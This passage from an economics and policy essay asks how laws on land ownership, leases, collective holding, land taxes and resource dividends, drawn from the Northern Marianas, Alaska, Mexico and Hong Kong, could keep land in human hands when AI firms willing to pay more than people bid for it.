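The Northern Marianas have the strictest rule for companies. Every director and every owner of voting shares must be of Northern Marianas descent, and a company that stops qualifying forfeits its land to the government. A similar law could require human directors and shareholders, but an AI-run company could easily comply, because its directors could approve whatever the AI recommended.

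Whether it matters that an AI manages a company's land depends partly on who gets the money. If human shareholders receive the profits, people still benefit from the land. But suppose the land earns $1 million a year and the company owes an AI lender $980,000 a year in interest. People then own all the shares but receive 2 per cent of the income. A useful rule would therefore have to cover loans and management contracts as well as shares.

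A lease can also transfer almost everything except the title, though how much it transfers depends on how patient the tenant is. The table uses the plot that rents for $10,000, with the tenant paying for the whole lease in advance.

| Length of lease | Value to a person who discounts at 6% | Value to an AI firm that discounts at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | $192,000 | $252,000 |
| 55 years | $265,000 | $412,000 |
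| 99 years | $314,000 | $616,000 |
| Ownership | $333,000 | $1 million |

A 99-year lease is worth 94 per cent as much as ownership to the person but only 62 per cent as much to the AI firm, which places much more value on the years after the lease ends. A cap on lease length therefore restricts patient buyers more than ordinary ones. Under a 55-year cap, the firm would still pay the owner up to $412,000 for a lease, more than a human buyer would pay to own the land.

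The same figures show why a cap might not last. Getting the land back after a 55-year lease is worth about $69,000 to the owner today, but the AI firm would pay up to $588,000 more to own the plot for ever than to lease it. Both would want the law changed, and only the owner's descendants would have much reason to object.

Lawmakers in the Marianas have already moved in this direction. The maximum lease rose from 40 years to 55 in the 1980s, and Erediano, in *Legislative initiative to extend land lease terms to 99 years*, reports a senator's proposal to extend it again. In January 2026 another senator introduced the Northern Marianas Commonwealth Legislature's *Senate Legislative Initiative No. 24-04* (2026), which would widen the exception for flats to include the lobbies, stairs and parking beneath them. This would be a reasonable fix for people who own a flat but may lose the right to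 reach it after 55 years. It would also let outsiders hold a permanent interest in property at ground level, which the original exception avoided.

### Alaska's corporations

A group can also hold land jointly and vote on whether its members may sell. Congress set up such an arrangement in the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971. The act settled Native claims to Alaska by transferring about 44 million acres, roughly an eighth of the state, to new regional and village corporations. Most Alaska Natives then alive received shares in these corporations.

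The act barred shareholders from selling their shares for 20 years. After that, an outside company could have bought a majority of a corporation's shares and gained control of its land. Many shareholders were poor, and, like Māori owners whose neighbours were selling, they might have got a better price by selling early than by waiting and being left in a minority. In 1987, Congress extended the bar indefinitely unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. As of the early 2020s, no regional corporation had done so.

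Suppose a corporation has 1,000 shareholders with one vote each. In a vote on lifting the bar, 450 are in favour, 250 are against, and 300 don't vote.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| The bar expires on a set date | Shares can be sold |
| A majority of votes cast lifts the bar | Shares can be sold |
| A majority of all votes lifts the bar | The bar stays, 51 votes short |
| 60 per cent of all members lift the bar | The bar stays, 150 votes short |

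Alaska's original limit on sale was due to expire on a set date. The 1987 amendments instead require a majority of all eligible votes to lift it, so people who are undecided, ill or out of reach in effect vote to keep the land. New Zealand's rule for meetings of owners made selling easier, because five people could approve a sale on behalf of hundreds.

The bar applies only to shares, so a corporation's directors can still sell its land. In the 1990s, several Native corporations sold large areas, or the right to log and develop them, to public agencies that wanted to protect habitat after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. An AI buyer could approach the directors in the same way. A group that wanted to keep its land would also need to require a membership vote on land sales and long leases.

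Children born after 1971 got shares only if they inherited them or if existing shareholders voted to issue more, which would reduce everyone else's dividend. Only some corporations issued more. If humanity held land through a fixed set of shares, a growing number of people could end up without any shares, even if nobody sold to an AI.

### Mexico's ejidos

After its revolution, Mexico granted land to village bodies called ejidos, whose members could farm their plots but not legally sell or rent them. A 1992 reform let each ejido's assembly vote to allow members to convert their plots into private property, which they could then sell to anyone. Ejidos and indigenous communities hold about half the country's land.

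The assembly needs a two-thirds majority of those present. Three-quarters of members have to attend the first meeting, so at least half of all members have to agree. If too few attend, a later meeting can go ahead with just over half of all members, and about a third of the membership can then approve the decision. This makes approval considerably easier than in Alaska.

Few ejidos used the power at first. Most had joined a national programme to survey and certify plots by the time it ended in 2006, but only a few per cent of ejido land had become fully private. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of that land went to outsiders. Members had been selling and renting informally before the reform, and many sales were still never registered afterwards. The reform also let members sell to each other without converting their plots.

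These low figures suggest that owners are in no hurry to leave a collective when they have no large offer for their land. They are less encouraging about whether people would keep their land if AI buyers made such offers. Most ejido land is far from any eager buyer, and members who took full title were often near growing cities or tourist coasts, where land was worth much more.

The vote in Mexico also differs from the one in Alaska because, once an ejido's assembly agrees, each member decides alone whether to take private title. The village can then be sold plot by plot, even if some members want it to stay together. When a converted plot is first sold, relatives, people who have worked it and other members get a chance to buy it at the same price. That helps against an ordinary buyer, but few neighbours could match an AI firm that offers three times what the plot is worth to them.

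### Public land and public dividends

If the government owns the land, private owners can't sell it. The government can lease the land to the highest bidder and share the rent, so once the lease ends, a patient buyer has no more claim to the land than anyone else.

The Department of Public Lands in the Northern Marianas (CNMI) can lease public land for up to 40 years, with a possible 15-year extension, and must get the best terms available on the market. The Marianas Public Land Trust (2026) invests the net revenue. In 2025 the senate president proposed paying some of the trust's earnings directly to registered voters of Northern Marianas descent (RNZ, *CNMI Senate president proposes amendment to allow cash dividends for indigenous voters*, 2025).

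A duty to get the best terms protects the public from cheap leases to insiders. If AIs could bid, it would also require the department to lease them any field for which they offered the most, leaving the islanders with more income but less room. A government that wanted people to have both would have to reserve some land for them and accept less rent for it.

Public leases also don't always end on the date in the contract. Hong Kong's government owns nearly all the land there and leases it out. Many leases were due to expire in 1997 or 2047, and the government extended most of them by 50 years for a modest annual charge rather than take back people's homes. A government with thousands of AI firms as tenants might do the same, particularly if they provided most of its revenue.

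Alaska has the best-known system for sharing resource income. Since 1976, its constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into the Permanent Fund, which was worth more than $80 billion in 2025. Since 1982, the state has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend, usually between several hundred and about two thousand dollars. Residents cannot sell their right to future dividends to a stranger. Children qualify as well as adults, whereas many children of Alaska Native corporation shareholders have no shares of their own.

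Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022, when oil revenue fell. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend needs legislative approval like any other spending. Although residents are fond of the dividend, the state put other spending first. A land dividend that people relied on to live would need the stronger protection Alaska gives the principal.

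### Taxing the value of land

A land value tax shares rent without transferring any titles. The owner pays a percentage of what the bare site could earn, so building a better house or barn doesn't raise the tax.

Such a tax also weakens patient buyers. Suppose it takes 80 per cent of the plot's $10,000 rent. The most a person would pay for the plot falls from $333,000 to $67,000, and the most the AI firm would pay falls from $1 million to $200,000. The firm still bids three times as much as the person, but the difference between their bids shrinks from $667,000 to $133,000. The owner has less reason to sell, though the tax also removes most of the plot's sale value.

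Trammell and Patel point out that the tax can't raise more than the total rent from natural resources, now about 5 per cent of income, because nobody will want to own land if the tax exceeds its rent. World output is roughly $14,000 a person, so collecting all the rent would raise about $700 each. In the earlier example, where other inputs grow 100-fold and land keeps its 5 per cent share, total rent rises 79-fold and the tax would raise about $55,000 a person. Trammell and Patel still don't think this would be enough to limit inequality, since the other 95 per cent of income would go mostly to owners of capital. They would tax capital too, although its owners can move it abroad, or eventually to international waters or space.

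The tax can force people off their land for the same reason that it raises money. Suppose 100 households each own one plot and earn $50,000 a year from work. The tax takes 80 per cent of the rent each plot could earn, and the government divides the revenue equally among the households. At first every plot could rent for $10,000 a year, so each household pays $8,000 and gets $8,000 back. Then a new power line makes half the plots attractive to AI firms, which would pay $100,000 a year to rent each one.

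| | Plot near the power line | Plot elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Income from work | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Land tax | −$80,000 | −$8,000 |
| Equal dividend | +$44,000 | +$44,000 |
| Left to live on | $14,000 | $86,000 |

A household near the poverty line, with an income of $14,000, can barely afford to stay on its land. If it leases its plot to an AI firm for $100,000 and rents another for $10,000, it has $104,000 left. The household is better off financially, but a family like Ida Huddleston's would see the move as an eviction.

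The tax forces out only households whose land is worth much more than average. If all 100 plots had risen to $100,000 a year, each household would pay $80,000 and get $80,000 back. Taxing land that AI firms already own also helps households stay, as long as only people receive the dividend. If the firms owned another 100 plots worth $100,000 a year each, the dividend would be $124,000, and the household near the power line could stay with $94,000 to spend.

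The outcome depends on the government paying out the land tax revenue. If it spent the revenue on something else, all the households close to breaking even would owe more than they earned. A government that answered to AI firms could use a high land tax to clear people off good sites without breaking any property law, because the tax on a flat would equal whatever a room full of servers could earn in the same spot.

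### Deferring the tax

Governments usually help owners who have valuable land but little cash by letting them defer property tax. British Columbia and several American states have let older homeowners postpone the tax until they sell or die, with the debt secured on the house. This lets the owner stay in the house, and the government eventually collects the tax with interest.

Deferral works much better for a light tax than a heavy one. Suppose rents grow by 3 per cent a year, the government charges 6 per cent interest, and an owner defers the entire tax rather than paying some of it from a dividend.

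| Share of rent that the tax takes | Years until the debt equals the plot's sale price |
|---|---|
| 20% | 56 |
| 50% | 24 |
| 80% | 8 |

The heavy tax makes the debt grow faster and lowers the value of the plot that secures it. In the power-line example, a household that put its whole dividend towards the tax and deferred the remaining $36,000 a year could stay for about 15 years. That would let many retired people die at home, but their children would inherit a plot with no value left. A family that wanted to stay for generations would need an exemption instead, perhaps for a fixed area of land per person.

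### Which prices should an income follow?

Korinek and Stiglitz suggested an income that keeps up with the price of scarce factors as an alternative to giving people land. A government might find it more natural to adjust the income for general inflation, as it does with most pensions, but that income would soon diverge from one tied to scarce factors.

Suppose each person receives $20,000 a year and a plot rents for $10,000 a year. Land rent rises by 3 per cent a year while general prices stay the same, so after 50 years the plot rents for about $43,800. An income tied to general prices is still $20,000, which buys as much food and clothing as before but covers less than half the rent. Tying the income to land rent instead would raise it to about $87,700, enough to rent the plot and have $43,900 left.

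The land-linked income is less expensive than it looks. If it starts at a fifth of all rent and the population is stable, it remains a fifth, so a land tax can always pay for it. The income tied to general prices, by contrast, falls to less than 5 per cent of rent. That would leave a large and growing surplus, and landowners would presumably ask for lower taxes.

Land rents can also fall, for instance if computing moves to orbit. If they halved, people with a land-linked income could still rent the same plot but would have half as much for everything else. Guaranteeing people whichever income was higher would protect them whether rents rose or fell, but the government would have to save some revenue from good years to pay for it.

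### The rising price of keeping a ban

An income linked to rent would let people bid for land, but they could still leave it to machines. A ban on AI use would prevent that, at a cost that rises with AI demand. The Earth has about 1.6 hectares of land per person, excluding Antarctica. Suppose the law reserves a tenth of it, or 0.16 hectares each, for human use, and people would otherwise rent that land out and share the money. Today, when farmers are the main bidders, the rule costs almost nothing. If AI firms would pay $21,900 a hectare each year, the rent from a surplus of one cent per kilowatt-hour of solar power, each person gives up about $3,500 a year. If they would pay $94,000, the earlier ceiling set by the price of gas power, each person gives up about $15,000 a year, or $60,000 for a family of four, for land they might rarely visit.

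Politicians would then hear the argument that Jude Hofschneider, president of the Marianas senate, made for repealing Article XII. He asked whether someone who can't use an asset to its full potential really owns it, and noted that not all owners want to stay on the islands (Saipan Tribune, *‘It’s time to talk about Article 12’*). The proposal would have removed the restriction on sale (Saipan Tribune, *‘Let NMD landowners make decisions on their lands’*). Most people who testified at public hearings opposed it, and the senate dropped it (Saipan Tribune, *Move to amend Art. 12 shelved*).

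That is a good sign for bans, especially since outsiders had been willing to pay high prices for Marianas land. Nansay's $1.1 million was about eleven times what the three plots had cost, similar to the multiple that Kentucky farmers refused. An amendment also needs approval from three-quarters of both houses and a popular vote. But people who speak at hearings may care more about land than those who stay at home, and the islanders have not yet faced offers that keep doubling.

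Sharing the rent from land outside the reserve would make the ban easier to keep. Suppose AI firms pay $94,000 a hectare each year for the nine-tenths of the Earth's land outside the reserve, and everyone gets an equal share, about $135,000 a year. Opening the reserve would add $15,000, or 11 per cent, to each person's share. The gain would still be 11 per cent if rents doubled again. Without a share of the outside rent, people would have only the little they could earn, and many more of them would vote to repeal the ban for an extra $15,000.

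An equal dividend wouldn't satisfy individual owners inside the reserve. If the reserve were repealed, a farmer there with 100 acres could earn $3.8 million a year by leasing to AI firms, and so would have a strong reason to fund a repeal campaign. The law could reduce that incentive by sending any rent from released land into the common dividend, so that the farmer gained no more from repeal than anyone else.
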